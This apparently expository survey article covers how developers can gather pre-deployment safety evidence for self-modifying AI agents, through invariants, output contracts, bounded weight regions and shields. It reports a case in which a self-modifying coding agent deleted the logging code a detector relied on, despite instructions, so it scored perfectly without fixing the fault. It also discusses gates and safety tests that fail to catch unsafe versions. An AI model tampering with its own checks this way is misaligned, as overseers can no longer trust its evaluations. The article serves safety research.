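# Evidence for the Safety of Self-Changing AI Agents Before Deployment

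## Agents that change themselves and what a safety claim about them says

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. Many agents have fixed parts, so the program in use remains the one that was tested. An adaptive agent's behaviour changes with its experience. A self-evolving agent is an adaptive agent that updates its own weights, memory, tools or workflow as part of its normal operation. Developers usually support a claim that software is safe by testing it and then releasing the version they tested. A self-evolving agent may replace that version soon after release, so its developers need evidence that also covers later versions before anyone has observed them in operation.

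Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, call an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions, feedback or execution traces update "reusable state" inside its loop and so change its later behaviour. Reusable state is any stored information that outlasts the event that produced it and can affect later decisions. An agent that writes notes and later acts on them qualifies, but a chatbot that looks things up in an unchanging library does not. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, define the term more narrowly. Some signal of success must direct the changes, the changes must persist across sessions, and the agent must make them without a person approving each step. The wider definition suits questions of evidence better, because human approval is also a check on changes and can fail like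 any other check.

### The update loop

A coding agent that rewrites its own tools is a convenient example because each change can be read in its code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent. It started with a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Eighty iterations produced a family of modified copies, the best of which solved 50% of the tasks on a coding benchmark, compared with 20% for the original. Other systems change faster, such as Live-SWE-agent, which alters its tools while working on a task and is covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

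The loop has five steps:

1. The agent acts, for instance by trying to repair a fault in a code repository.
2. It receives feedback: error messages, test results, a score.
3. It proposes a change to itself. Zhang and colleagues' agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, names a feature it lacks and writes the code for it.
4. A gate, the rule that decides whether a change goes through, accepts or rejects the proposal.
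5. The system commits an accepted change, and the changed version does the acting in the next round.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write the last two steps as

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the gate accepts the candidate} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A_t$ is the incumbent, the version in use at round $t$, and $\tilde{A}_{t+1}$ is the candidate, the changed version that might replace it. (Zhang and colleagues keep an archive of many versions instead of a single incumbent, and any of them may become the parent of the next candidate.)

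Chen and colleagues divide $A_t$ into the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the order of steps and the routing of work between models. Changes to some parts affect more of the agent's behavior than changes to others. A remark that one user prefers fast results at a higher price has little effect as a passing note, but the same words in a workflow rule can affect every later task. The parts also differ in how easily a developer can undo a change. Lin and colleagues hold that nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights, whereas edits to text are reversible. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore the whole earlier model, but she cannot easily remove one bad lesson and keep the good ones.

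Much depends on the gate a new version must pass to be accepted, and gates differ widely. Zhang and colleagues admitted to the archive any candidate that compiled and could still edit code, whatever its score. Two ancestors of their best agent scored lower than their own parents. They wanted to allow such detours because these sometimes lead to better designs, but acceptance therefore didn't show that a version was better than its parent, let alone safer. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that builds the next version by reasoning about the code, without running candidates on downstream tasks.

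Even when a gate does run tests, the results may be a poor guide. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), validation at selection time agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. Added safeguards cut harmful commits from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%, so the gate became more cautious but not more accurate. *DoppelVet* (2026) isolates a harder case, in which two updates give the checker identical evidence but lead to different safety outcomes. A gate that looks only at that evidence cannot tell them apart.

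### Why a test of version 1 is not a test of version 20

The file-editing tool in Zhang and colleagues' starting agent had an `edit` command that overwrote the entire file. The modification that produced agent 24 in the archive replaced this command with `str_replace`, which swaps one passage of text for another and returns an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. If a developer had spent a month establishing that the starting agent uses `edit` safely, those results would be about a command that agent 24 no longer has.

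Results about the unchanged parts do not fully carry over either. Although the model's weights are the same, it now encounters new errors, and it might respond by running a shell command that alters every occurrence at once. By version 20, nineteen such changes in the model's circumstances may have accumulated. Zhou and colleagues make the related point that passing tests support only the current software under the conditions checked.

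A change can also make the test itself unreliable. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set their agent to fix a known fault in which the language model sometimes wrote out an invented tool call, with invented results, instead of calling the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the program insert special markers at every real tool call, then searched the model's plain text for copies of them. After two modifications, one agent earned a perfect score without fixing the fault. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the detector had nothing to find.

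A designer can keep the gate out of a self-evolving agent's reach, as Zhang and colleagues did with the archive and the rule for choosing parents. Lin and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that all self-evolving agents lack a fixed anchor because every component can change, "including the verification and defense logic". Zhang and colleagues also hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, but the episode with the markers still happened because those functions took their input from logs that the agent's own code produced.

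### The parts of a safety claim

The claim "the agent is safe" is too vague to support or refute. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) gives a better example, using an imaginary water heater that retunes its own controller. The heater is in a hazardous state when the water flowing out exceeds 90 °C for more than 2 seconds, which anyone can check with a thermometer and a clock.

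A safety claim needs more than a precisely defined harm. The international vocabulary standard for assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), lists properties, conditions, consequences, and uncertainty and confidence among its basic concepts. A usable claim about a self-evolving agent has five parts.

| Part | Question it settles | An example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
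| Harm | Which event counts as a failure? | The agent deletes or overwrites a file outside the repository it is working on |
| System covered | Which versions, with which tools and permissions? | Versions 1 to 20, each with shell access inside a sandbox |
| Operating domain | Under which conditions? | Repair requests for Python projects, with no hostile instructions hidden in the files |
| Period | For how long? | The first 100,000 tasks |
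| Permitted failure rate, or confidence | How often may it fail, and how sure is the developer? | At most 1 task in 10,000, with 95% confidence |

The failure rate, which describes how often the agent fails, is easy to confuse with the confidence, which describes how strongly the evidence supports a claim about that rate. An agent may fail less than once in 10,000 tasks, but a developer who has run only fifty tasks does not have enough evidence to claim this.

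The operating domain deserves suspicion, because a developer can make almost any claim true by narrowing the domain. One of Diemert and Weber's controller settings is suitable only when the incoming water is fast-flowing and colder than 2 °C, so it is fine in a northern town but dangerous elsewhere. If the coding agent's users start sending it repositories that strangers have filled with hostile instructions, the claim in the table is still true but no longer applies. This gap between the cases tested and the cases met later is called distribution shift. A self-evolving agent can cause it by improving, if people then give it harder and riskier work.

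### Three claims that sound alike

Most of the confusion about self-changing agents is about which system a safety claim covers (the "system covered" row). A *version claim* is that one version, such as version 1, stays within the permitted failure rate. A *change claim* is that each accepted change is safe. A *sequence claim* is that every version, from the first to the last, stays within the permitted rate. People who release a self-changing agent generally need a sequence claim but tend to have a version claim.

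A hypothetical coding agent shows how a safety claim about one version can fail to cover a later one. Version 1 can write only inside its repository, and thorough testing confirms this. Version 12 adds a clean-up tool that deletes temporary files listed in the agent's memory. Version 17 lets the memory store file paths found in users' bug reports. From then on, a bug report that mentions a file can cause the agent to delete that file. The original claim is still true of version 1. Drift can also be gradual and happen without anyone intending harm. In an experiment from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the success rate of attacks on an agent rose from about 52% to over 55% during more than 800 steps of harmless tasks.

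The same case is a problem for the change claim, because the harm occurs only when the agent has both the clean-up tool and the richer memory. A reviewer who looked at either one by itself would probably approve it.

Whether a change claim supports a sequence claim depends on what "safe change" means. Write $S(v)$ for "version $v$ is within the permitted failure rate". If the gate accepts only changes that turn a safe version into a safe version, then

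$$S(v_1) \ \text{ and } \ \big(S(v_t) \Rightarrow S(v_{t+1}) \text{ for every } t\big) \quad \text{together give} \quad S(v_t) \text{ for every } t.$$

This is ordinary mathematical induction, and $S$ is then an invariant: a property that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves.

"Safe change" often means something weaker. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates absolute claims, that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, from marginal claims, that it is at least as safe as the previous version. Marginal claims are easier to test, but in practice they include a tolerance, and the tolerances add up over successive changes. Suppose version 1 fails in 0.5% of tasks, the limit is 1%, and the gate accepts any candidate whose failure rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above the current version's. Version 7 could then fail in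 1.1% of tasks and version 20 in 2.4%, even though every change met the gate's rule. The gate's errors also add up, so statistical gates need an error budget for the whole sequence. If each acceptance has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all nineteen changes up to version 20 are right is about 83%.

### Verification, validation and deployment experiments

Verification means checking that a system meets a written specification. In one small example, agent 24 wrote both a new `str_replace` command and five tests for it. One test creates a file in which the same line occurs three times, requests a replacement, and checks that the command returns an error and leaves the file unchanged.

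Validation means checking that the specification, model or test represents the real need and the real world. The command could pass all five tests and meet its specification, "replace the passage only if it occurs exactly once", but still replace a unique passage in the wrong file, perhaps one that holds a company's payment settings. Validation is needed to check whether that rule captures what users need to be safe, because further tests of the command against the same rule cannot show this.

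The terms "testing", "validation" and "verification" are not used consistently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) groups testing and validation as sources of empirical evidence and reserves "verification" for formal guarantees. Grouping methods by the question they answer would instead put some tests and proofs together, because both can show that a program meets its specification. Zheng and colleagues also stress that a model's strong benchmark performance does not establish that the system around it behaves correctly. Similarly, good test results for a tool do not establish that the agent using it behaves correctly.

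The most direct way to validate an agent is a deployment experiment, in which the agent acts on real users or real systems and somebody observes the results. Zhang and colleagues instead ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with time limits, and did not deploy the resulting agents in real development environments.

### Why evidence may have to come first

According to Diemert and Weber, a designer can show before release that a system's adaptations are safe if the whole set of options is known at design time. The set can be infinite, such as a continuous range of controller settings, as long as an argument covers all of it. When the options are too many or too open-ended to define in advance, as when the heater's controller is a neural network that the system keeps rebuilding, nobody can show at design time that each one is safe. The same is true of an agent that can write any code for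 its own tools.

For such systems, Diemert and Weber follow safety researcher Philip Koopman's proposal to do rigorous though imperfect work before deployment, then monitor closely. Their heater resets its controller if the water has spent too long near the limit, for example more than 60 seconds within the past hour. This is sensible for a heater because problems can be detected before it scalds anyone, and a reset returns it to a safe state.

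A coding agent may give no warning before it causes an accident. Its first observed failure may be deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a password, and restoring the previous version of the agent does not recover the data or make the password secret again. Some trials are also dangerous in themselves, because testing whether an agent misuses a live system's credentials requires giving it those credentials. Even a harmless trial of version 1 yields observations of that version only. Version 20 does not exist yet, and its code may depend on tasks that nobody has set.

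There are three sources of evidence for an agent's safety before deployment. A proof derives a safety property from a mathematical description of the agent and of the changes it may make. Statistical testing runs a version of the agent on a sample of cases to infer an upper limit on its failure rate in the population the sample came from. Simulation places the agent in an artificial environment, where its failures hurt nobody, and records what it does.

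Statistical tests, simulations and proofs each support a claim only if certain assumptions hold. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes the logic safety engineers use, in which an inference derives a claim from premises in a stated context, and confidence in the claim depends on confidence in the inference and in every premise. For the coding agent, a statistical test assumes that future tasks resemble the sample, and a simulation assumes that the agent behaves in a copied repository as it would in a real one. A proof that the agent never writes outside its repository may assume that the file system contains no symbolic links, which are entries that look like local files but lead elsewhere. If version 20 follows such a link and overwrites a file outside the repository, the proof's reasoning is still valid, but its assumption was false.

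## Proofs that cover every permitted change

A proof about a self-evolving agent has to cover versions that do not exist yet. If the first version satisfies an invariant and every permitted change preserves it, then by induction every later version satisfies it too. A developer cannot list all the edits an agent might make, but she can restrict the agent to changes that a single argument covers.

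Suppose she wants to prove that the coding agent never deletes a file outside its repository. Version 1 has this property, but it is too weak to support an induction, since version 17 in the earlier example lost it through a change to the memory. She needs a stronger property that survives such changes, such as "every file operation passes through one checking function, which refuses any path outside the repository". If the agent may rewrite its tools, memory and prompts but can neither edit that function nor reach the disk by another route, every permitted change preserves the stronger property, which implies the one she wanted.

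The software itself has to enforce the restriction, because an agent may disregard an instruction, as Zhang and colleagues' agent did with the detection markers.

In the designs below, a developer or a separate program supplies the proof. An agent that has to prove things about its own successor faces further difficulties. Each design restricts either the output of each model call, the size of a change to the weights, or the actions that reach the outside world.

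### Contracts on model outputs

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, built a system in which a language model, the planner, writes agent programs and improves them over several rounds. These programs call other models, whose weights may change through further training. The developer supplies a contract, which consists of a precondition $\Phi$ on the input and a postcondition $\Psi$ on the output. The agent $f$ must satisfy

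$$\Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

In one task, the agent receives a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and must add annotations that let the checker prove the program correct. Agents sometimes cheat by changing the program itself, such as a variable's starting value, so that it is easy to prove. The contract therefore requires that, for any valid Dafny program, the output is also a valid program and differs from the input only in its annotations.

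Nobody can prove directly that a large language model will always do this. Banerjee and colleagues instead wrap each model call in a small program that works as follows:

1. It writes a prompt and asks the model for an output.
2. It tests the output against the contract for that call.
3. If the output passes, the program returns it.
4. If not, the program adds the failed conditions to the prompt and asks again, for up to five attempts in the experiments.
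5. If every attempt fails, it runs a fallback, a short ordinary program that the Dafny checker has already proved to meet the contract.

For the annotation task, the fallback returns the original program unchanged. This is usually no help, but it cannot violate the contract.

Every output the wrapper returns has either passed the test or come from the fallback, and it satisfies the contract in both cases. This proof does not depend on the model's weights, so it holds for any weights, including those that later training produces.

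A small example from the same work shows how search, verification and learning fit together. The agent must recover a hidden formula, $\sqrt{1.23x}$ for positive $x$, from noisy data. Its contract requires the answer to be at least $x^{0.8}$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1, and at least $\sqrt{x}$ when $x$ is larger.

- **Search.** The planner proposes programs with blanks for small neural networks to fill. One candidate is a straight line, $ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ anywhere between 0 and 1. Another is the curve $ax^d$, with $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8.
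- **Verification.** The Dafny checker rejects the line, because $a = b = 0$ gives zero everywhere. It accepts the curve. Below 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger value, so $x^d$ is at least $x^{0.8}$. Above 1, $x^d$ is at least $\sqrt{x}$. Multiplying by a number no smaller than 1 cannot reduce either value.
- **Learning.** Training adjusts $a$ and $d$ to fit the data and arrives at 1.11 and 0.503, which is very close to the hidden formula. No other values in the permitted ranges would have broken the contract, so training needs no safety check of its own.

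The existing proof thus covers any new weights. A new program needs its own proof, which the Dafny checker must accept before the program can be used.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on Dafny programs, on school mathematics problems that require a symbolic formula (GSM-Symbolic), and on customer service tasks governed by company rules on matters such as refunds (τ²-bench). The agent succeeds on a Dafny task if the checker proves the program and the agent has not altered it, on a mathematics problem if its formula is correct, and on a customer service task if it resolves the request.

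| Task | Model alone: success / violations | With contracts: success / violations | Final outputs from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% / 8.1% | 97.0% / 0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 68.7% / 10.3% | 89.1% / 0% | 7.9% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3% / 10.6% | 66.0% / 0% | 2.1% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 11.3% / 76.3% | 53.6% / 0% | 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2% / 68.4% | 52.6% / 0% | 21.6% |

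The proof already guaranteed zero violations, so the measured zeros mainly confirm that the software matches the proof. The success rates are more informative. On the airline task, the strict contract did not make the agent less useful. When the planner worked without contracts, its agents resolved fewer requests (44.7%) and broke the rules in 25.5% of conversations. Banerjee and colleagues think that contracts help by ruling out shortcuts, so the planner searches among better programs. The compliant airline agent still failed to resolve almost half of the requests.

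Of the experiments in the table, only the one on GSM-Symbolic applied the claim about changing weights. The Dafny experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model whose weights the researchers could not train, and training on τ²-bench's long conversations would have cost too much. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations before or after, although at most 50 problems were left for testing.

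The guarantee depends on several unproven assumptions. The developer supplies the checking functions and some basic facts about them, and Banerjee and colleagues treat the correctness of both as out of scope. They also assume that Dafny translates the verified program into Python faithfully, and that the supplied functions always finish and have no side effects. Deleting a file is a side effect, so the proof can cover the decision to issue a delete command but not the command's effect on the disk.

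The agent can no longer call a model without a wrapper or run a program that the checker cannot prove within a time limit. In the formula-recovery task, the system found a provable program in 33 of 35 cases. A program must also be able to test each call's contract on a single output. For example, a contract can require the output to be a valid Dafny program, but it cannot require that advice not mislead the customer.

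### A bounded region of weights

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) starts from a version known to be safe and shows that all versions with sufficiently similar weights are safe too. In the main example, a neural network with 240 parameters steers a simulated robot across a square area 20 units wide with three round obstacles. A version of the network is unsafe if the robot's centre enters an obstacle.

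The argument needs two numbers. The safety margin $m$ is the shortest distance between the robot's path and any obstacle, over a fixed list of 100 pairs of start and target positions. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how strongly the path responds to the parameters: if they change by a distance $d$, no point on the path moves by more than $L \times d$. (The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual parameters.)

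Write $\theta_0$ for the parameters of the safe version and $\theta$ for those of a candidate. The gate accepts the candidate only if its distance from $\theta_0$ is less than $r = m/L$. Then

$$\text{movement of the path} \;\le\; L \cdot \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert \;<\; L \cdot \frac{m}{L} \;=\; m.$$

The path moves by less than the margin, so it cannot reach an obstacle.

For the robot, $m = 0.326$ and $L = 44.57$, which gives $r = 0.0073$. A change of length 0.005 moves the path by at most 0.223 units and leaves at least 0.103 units of clearance. A change of length 0.01 could move the path by 0.446 units, which is more than the margin, so the gate rejects it even though the new version might be safe. The gate compares every candidate with the same original version, so many small accepted changes cannot add up to a large one. They could if the gate compared each version only with the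 one before.

In Scrivens's tests, all 200 random changes inside the region were safe. The gate took 0.01 milliseconds per check, while simulating the robot took 410 milliseconds.

The region is very small, however. If all 240 parameters change by the same amount, each can move by at most about 0.0005. Random changes with a typical size of 0.01 per parameter, which Scrivens used elsewhere in the study, would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of acceptance. A directed search inside the region improved the robot's performance by only about 3%.

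To go further, Scrivens moves to the best version found so far, checks its safety again, measures a new margin and draws a new region. Ten regions in a row improved performance by about 10%. In the run the paper describes step by step, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050 because better routes passed closer to the obstacles. The margin grew in another task that used a simulated arm and had no obstacles.

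This design restricts a self-evolving agent more than the small radius suggests, because it covers only changes to the parameters of a fixed network. Zhang and colleagues' coding agent leaves its weights unchanged and rewrites its tools. There is no useful way to measure the distance between two versions of a tool, since changing one character in a file path can change which file the agent deletes.

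### Proved and estimated values of L

The argument works only if $L$ is a true upper limit, and Scrivens did not prove the value of 44.57. Scrivens tried 300 changes to the parameters, took the strongest response, and multiplied it by 2.5 for safety. The path might respond more strongly to an untried change.

Scrivens also derives two limits mathematically for a network of this size, 112 and 3,227. With the same margin, these would reduce $r$ to about 0.0029 and 0.0001. Scrivens describes both limits as provable, but the smaller limit is based on how particular paths respond to small changes. A complete proof must therefore also show that the response is no stronger elsewhere in the region.

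In one of five runs of an experiment with a simulated arm and added obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe versions in 400 checks. A correct margin and a true upper limit would have made this impossible, so at least one of the proof's assumptions was false in that run.

No proved value of $L$ is available for language models of practical size. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) presents the bounded region as an exception to a theorem about gates that classify changes. It shows that a finite $L$ exists for a common type of language model when training changes only a small set of added weights, but calculating a usable value is still an open problem. The largest network with an analytical limit in these experiments has 17,408 parameters, while GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 124 million.

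For GPT-2, Scrivens therefore estimated $L$ from trial changes and multiplied the result by five. All 50 random changes inside the resulting region met the safety criterion. The guarantee depends on the estimate being at least as large as the true value. Scrivens states this condition and argues, fairly, that better estimation can strengthen the guarantee. But until someone proves an upper limit on $L$, the evidence for its value consists of samples, and the safety claim is subject to the weaknesses of sampling.

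### A fixed safeguard around a changing component

The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, lets one component change in any way. An unverified advanced controller runs a machine most of the time. When the machine comes near the edge of a safe set of states, a switch gives control to a simple, verified controller. The proof covers only the simple controller, the switch and the machine, so engineers can retrain or replace the advanced controller without redoing the proof.

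The safe set must leave out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts a state as safe only if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system in safe states forever, whatever the environment does.

A tank, for example, might overflow at 100 litres. Its open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and takes 3 seconds to close, during which water keeps flowing at the same rate. Closing the valve can therefore let in another 6 litres, so it must begin by the time the tank holds 94. The switch decides once a second, and leaving the valve open until the next decision can add 2 litres, so the switch permits this only up to 92. At 93 litres, the simple controller must take over and close the valve, even though the tank is not full.

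The safe set is an invariant here too, but the induction is over time steps instead of versions. If the tank is in a safe state now, the switch ensures that it will be in one a second later. This holds whether the command to leave the valve open came from version 1 or version 20 of the advanced controller.

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The method assumes that the probabilities of the next state are fixed and depend only on the current state and action, and that the designer has a suitable simplified model of the environment.

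Building that model by hand takes a lot of work. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates it automatically for small grid worlds, including one where the agent must cross slippery ground without falling into lava. In another, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield assumes the adversary always makes the move that is worst for the agent. The software computes each shield once, before training starts. This is possible because a grid world is a program with known rules, whereas a company's computer network does not come with a complete list of the ways it can respond.

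The design also needs a fallback that is safe from every state in the set. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. A safety wrapper slows the robot when radiation exceeds one threshold and halts it above a higher one. In both cases, the wrapper ignores operators' commands so that nobody can override it by mistake. Halting is a reasonable fallback for a slow ground vehicle, but the robot then stays in the radiation until someone retrieves it.

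A coding agent that is halfway through moving a company's database has no obvious safe fallback, because stopping, continuing and undoing the work could each lose data. A developer could avoid the problem by not assigning the agent such tasks, but this would make it much less useful.

A shielded agent may rewrite itself completely, as long as it cannot change or bypass the shield, which blocks only some of its actions. Shielding is therefore the most natural of these designs for agents that write their own code, if someone can define the safe set.

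### When nobody wrote the harm down

A specification may omit something that people need protection from. This is called the specification gap, and none of the three designs closes it.

A proof can be valid and still not cover the harm that occurs. Suppose a developer has proved that the coding agent never writes outside its repository, and the agent then copies a customer's password into a public file inside the repository. A contract that checks file paths accepts the output, and a shield that treats only writes outside the repository as unsafe allows the action. Scrivens's robot could likewise run into a person without violating its guarantee, because the margin measures the distance to three listed obstacles, none of which is a person.

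Selection can make this worse, because Banerjee and colleagues' system returns the highest-scoring program that satisfies the contract. If an unlisted harm raises the score, the system will tend to choose programs that cause it. Their contracts also don't cover computing resources, so an agent that complies fully could still run up an unexpectedly large bill.

Scrivens's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, unintentionally show that the guarantee can be no better than the safety test it relies on. In one training run, "safe" meant passing a test of ten hostile prompts, and all 42 versions that took this test passed. A second run used 50 prompts covering five types of attack, and 20 of 49 versions failed. The mechanism does work with any safety test, as Scrivens emphasises, but this includes weak tests. The GPT-2 experiment used an even weaker criterion,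 requiring only that the model's error in predicting ordinary text stay below twice its initial value. A model could meet that criterion and still have learned to insert security faults into code.

Some specifications cover harms that nobody has thought of, because they permit specific changes and forbid everything else. The Dafny contract, for example, permits changes only to annotations, so it excludes every way of tampering with the rest of the program. However, this rule was written after earlier agents had cheated by altering programs in ways that text comparisons missed. Such rules are also hard to apply to more open-ended tasks such as software repair, where the agent has to change the program and a rule that permits good repairs will also permit some bad ones.

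### When the model of the environment is wrong

Even with a perfect specification, a proof can fail because the world behaves differently from the model. Suppose the water tank stands outdoors and heavy rain adds another litre a second. At 92 litres the switch leaves the valve open. A second later the tank holds 95 litres, and 9 more enter while the valve closes. The tank overflows at 100 litres, although the specification named this harm and the arithmetic was right.

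The robot's guarantee fails in a similar way if its wheels slip more than the simulation allows, because both $m$ and $L$ describe simulated paths. It also doesn't cover any pair of start and target positions outside the list of 100. Output contracts are less vulnerable to such errors when they concern only the text of an output, as in the Dafny task. But in the airline task, the contract depends on what earlier tool calls returned. If the airline's records are wrong about a ticket, the agent can issue an improper refund that passes every check.

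A designer can protect against some errors by assuming the worst. If she allows for an inflow of 4 litres a second, the valve must begin to close by 88 litres, and the switch can leave it open only up to 84. This keeps the tank safe in the rain, but it holds less water on a dry day. In an open environment, it may be impossible to find an assumption that is pessimistic enough to be true but mild enough to let the agent work.

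Another response is to monitor the assumptions. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework, each assumption about sensors or control can have a monitor, and a violation automatically reopens the safety claim that depends on it. For the tank, a flow meter could trigger an alarm when the inflow exceeds 2 litres a second. Monitoring is useful after release, but it does not make the original assumption more likely to be true.

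### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes basing AI safety on proofs of this general kind. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee based on three components: a world model, which describes how the system's environment behaves; a safety specification; and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or a reliable upper limit on the probability of violating the specification.

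Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that testing and simulation explore a finite part of a system's behaviour, whereas model checking, an automatic method of proof, examines every behaviour possible in the model. This includes rare events and a clever attacker's moves, which a sample of tests can easily miss. A proof also gives the developer this guarantee before release.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, had argued a year earlier that existing methods could not deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components. They gave three main reasons:

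- The environment is often open and changing, as in city traffic.
- Precise specifications are often unavailable. Engineers turn to machine learning partly because they cannot program the task directly.
- Neural networks are too large to analyse. Verification methods already struggled with several thousand lines of ordinary code, and modern networks have millions or billions of neurons.

They recommended statistical guarantees, which limit how often a system fails instead of ruling failure out.

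The objection about size is now somewhat weaker, because output contracts and shields give guarantees without analyzing the network inside them, and its size hardly matters. The objections about specifications and environments are still strong, because these designs assume that the specification and the model of the environment are correct. Proof then depends on describing the agent's surroundings instead of the agent, so it helps most when the surroundings are easier to describe.

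*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers the critics by arguing that the world model does not have to be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and the system's use, but it must include every possible future effect relevant to the specification. A model of the file system and the agent's permissions may be enough to prove that "the agent never writes outside its repository", but proving that "the agent never helps anyone commit fraud" would require a model that predicts what people will do with the agent's work. The two sides therefore disagree most about harms that depend on human behaviour, where the critics currently have the better case.

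Work from 2026 supplies parts of what the proposal calls for. Banerjee and colleagues provide contracts that hold under any change to a model's weights, but they assume the checking functions are correct. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* automatically generates world models for its shields, but the worlds are small grids. Scrivens derives limits analytically for small networks and estimates them for large ones. None of this work supplies a verified world model for an agent that works on real companies' software. The developer of such an agent may therefore be able to prove narrow claims, such as which files it may write to, but needs other evidence for broader ones.

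## Whether an agent can prove its successor safe

In a more ambitious design than those in the previous section, the agent would write its own successor, prove that the successor is acceptable, and only then hand over control. This check would need no human effort and could approve changes of any size.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a design of this kind mathematically. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which acts on the world, and a proof searcher, which works as follows:

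1. The searcher writes a candidate program and builds a proof about it, using only listed axioms and rules of inference.
2. It checks whether the proof ends in the target theorem, which is that switching to the candidate at a stated time gives higher expected utility than continuing with the current program.
3. If it does, and the stated time has not passed, the machine hands control to the candidate, which may rewrite almost everything, including the searcher.
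4. If not, the search goes on.

In simplified notation, with $u$ for expected utility and $t$ for the time of the switch, the target theorem is

$$u(\text{switch at } t) \;>\; u(\text{keep searching at } t).$$

Continuing the search includes finding and adopting a better candidate later, so a machine that proves the inequality has shown that switching now beats waiting for any alternative its searcher would produce. The change Schmidhuber calls globally optimal is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the original searcher, so someone else might still write a better program.

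The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the searcher, it may be easy to prove that the change will save more time over the machine's lifetime than it takes to make.

The proof depends on axioms that the developer writes in advance. They describe:

- **the hardware**, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- **the initial software**, so that the machine can reason about its own code;
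- **the environment**, meaning which inputs may follow which outputs (this can be a set of possible probability distributions);
- **costs and rewards**, and the utility function that combines them;
- **mathematics**, including arithmetic and probability theory.

A false axiom about the environment can lead to a valid proof of a false conclusion, as with the water tank. Nobody has true axioms for all the software and people that a coding agent works with.

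Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. He acknowledges that in some environments it would never prove a target theorem. Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from this design but replaces the proofs with benchmark tests.

### A provably better agent can be less safe

Suppose the coding agent's utility function awards 1 point for each repaired fault and deducts 20 points for each task in which the agent overwrites a file outside its repository. A rewrite would raise the repair rate from 60% to 65% and the overwriting rate from zero to 1 task in 1,000. The agent would gain 0.05 points per task from repairs and lose 0.02 from overwriting, so it can prove that the rewrite is better, and it switches. The new version's overwriting rate is ten times the limit of 1 task in 10,000 set by the earlier example safety claim, even though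 every axiom was true and the proof was valid.

A penalty of 100 points would have prevented this. Schmidhuber also allows utility functions that reflect the worst case instead of the average. Neither change closes the specification gap, because a safeguard against an unlisted harm only adds time, so removing it counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's alternative target theorem, which replaces $>$ with $\geq$, is even looser because it lets the machine drop safeguards that have no effect on utility.

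The design also does not guarantee that every later change will need a proof. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher. Later versions could then change themselves without proving anything, although the original proof does have to account for how those changes affect utility.

A developer could instead require the agent to prove each action safe before taking it. Building a successor counts as an action, and every successor follows the same rule. This resembles the induction from the previous section, except that the agent cannot prove one of the steps.

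### Löb's theorem

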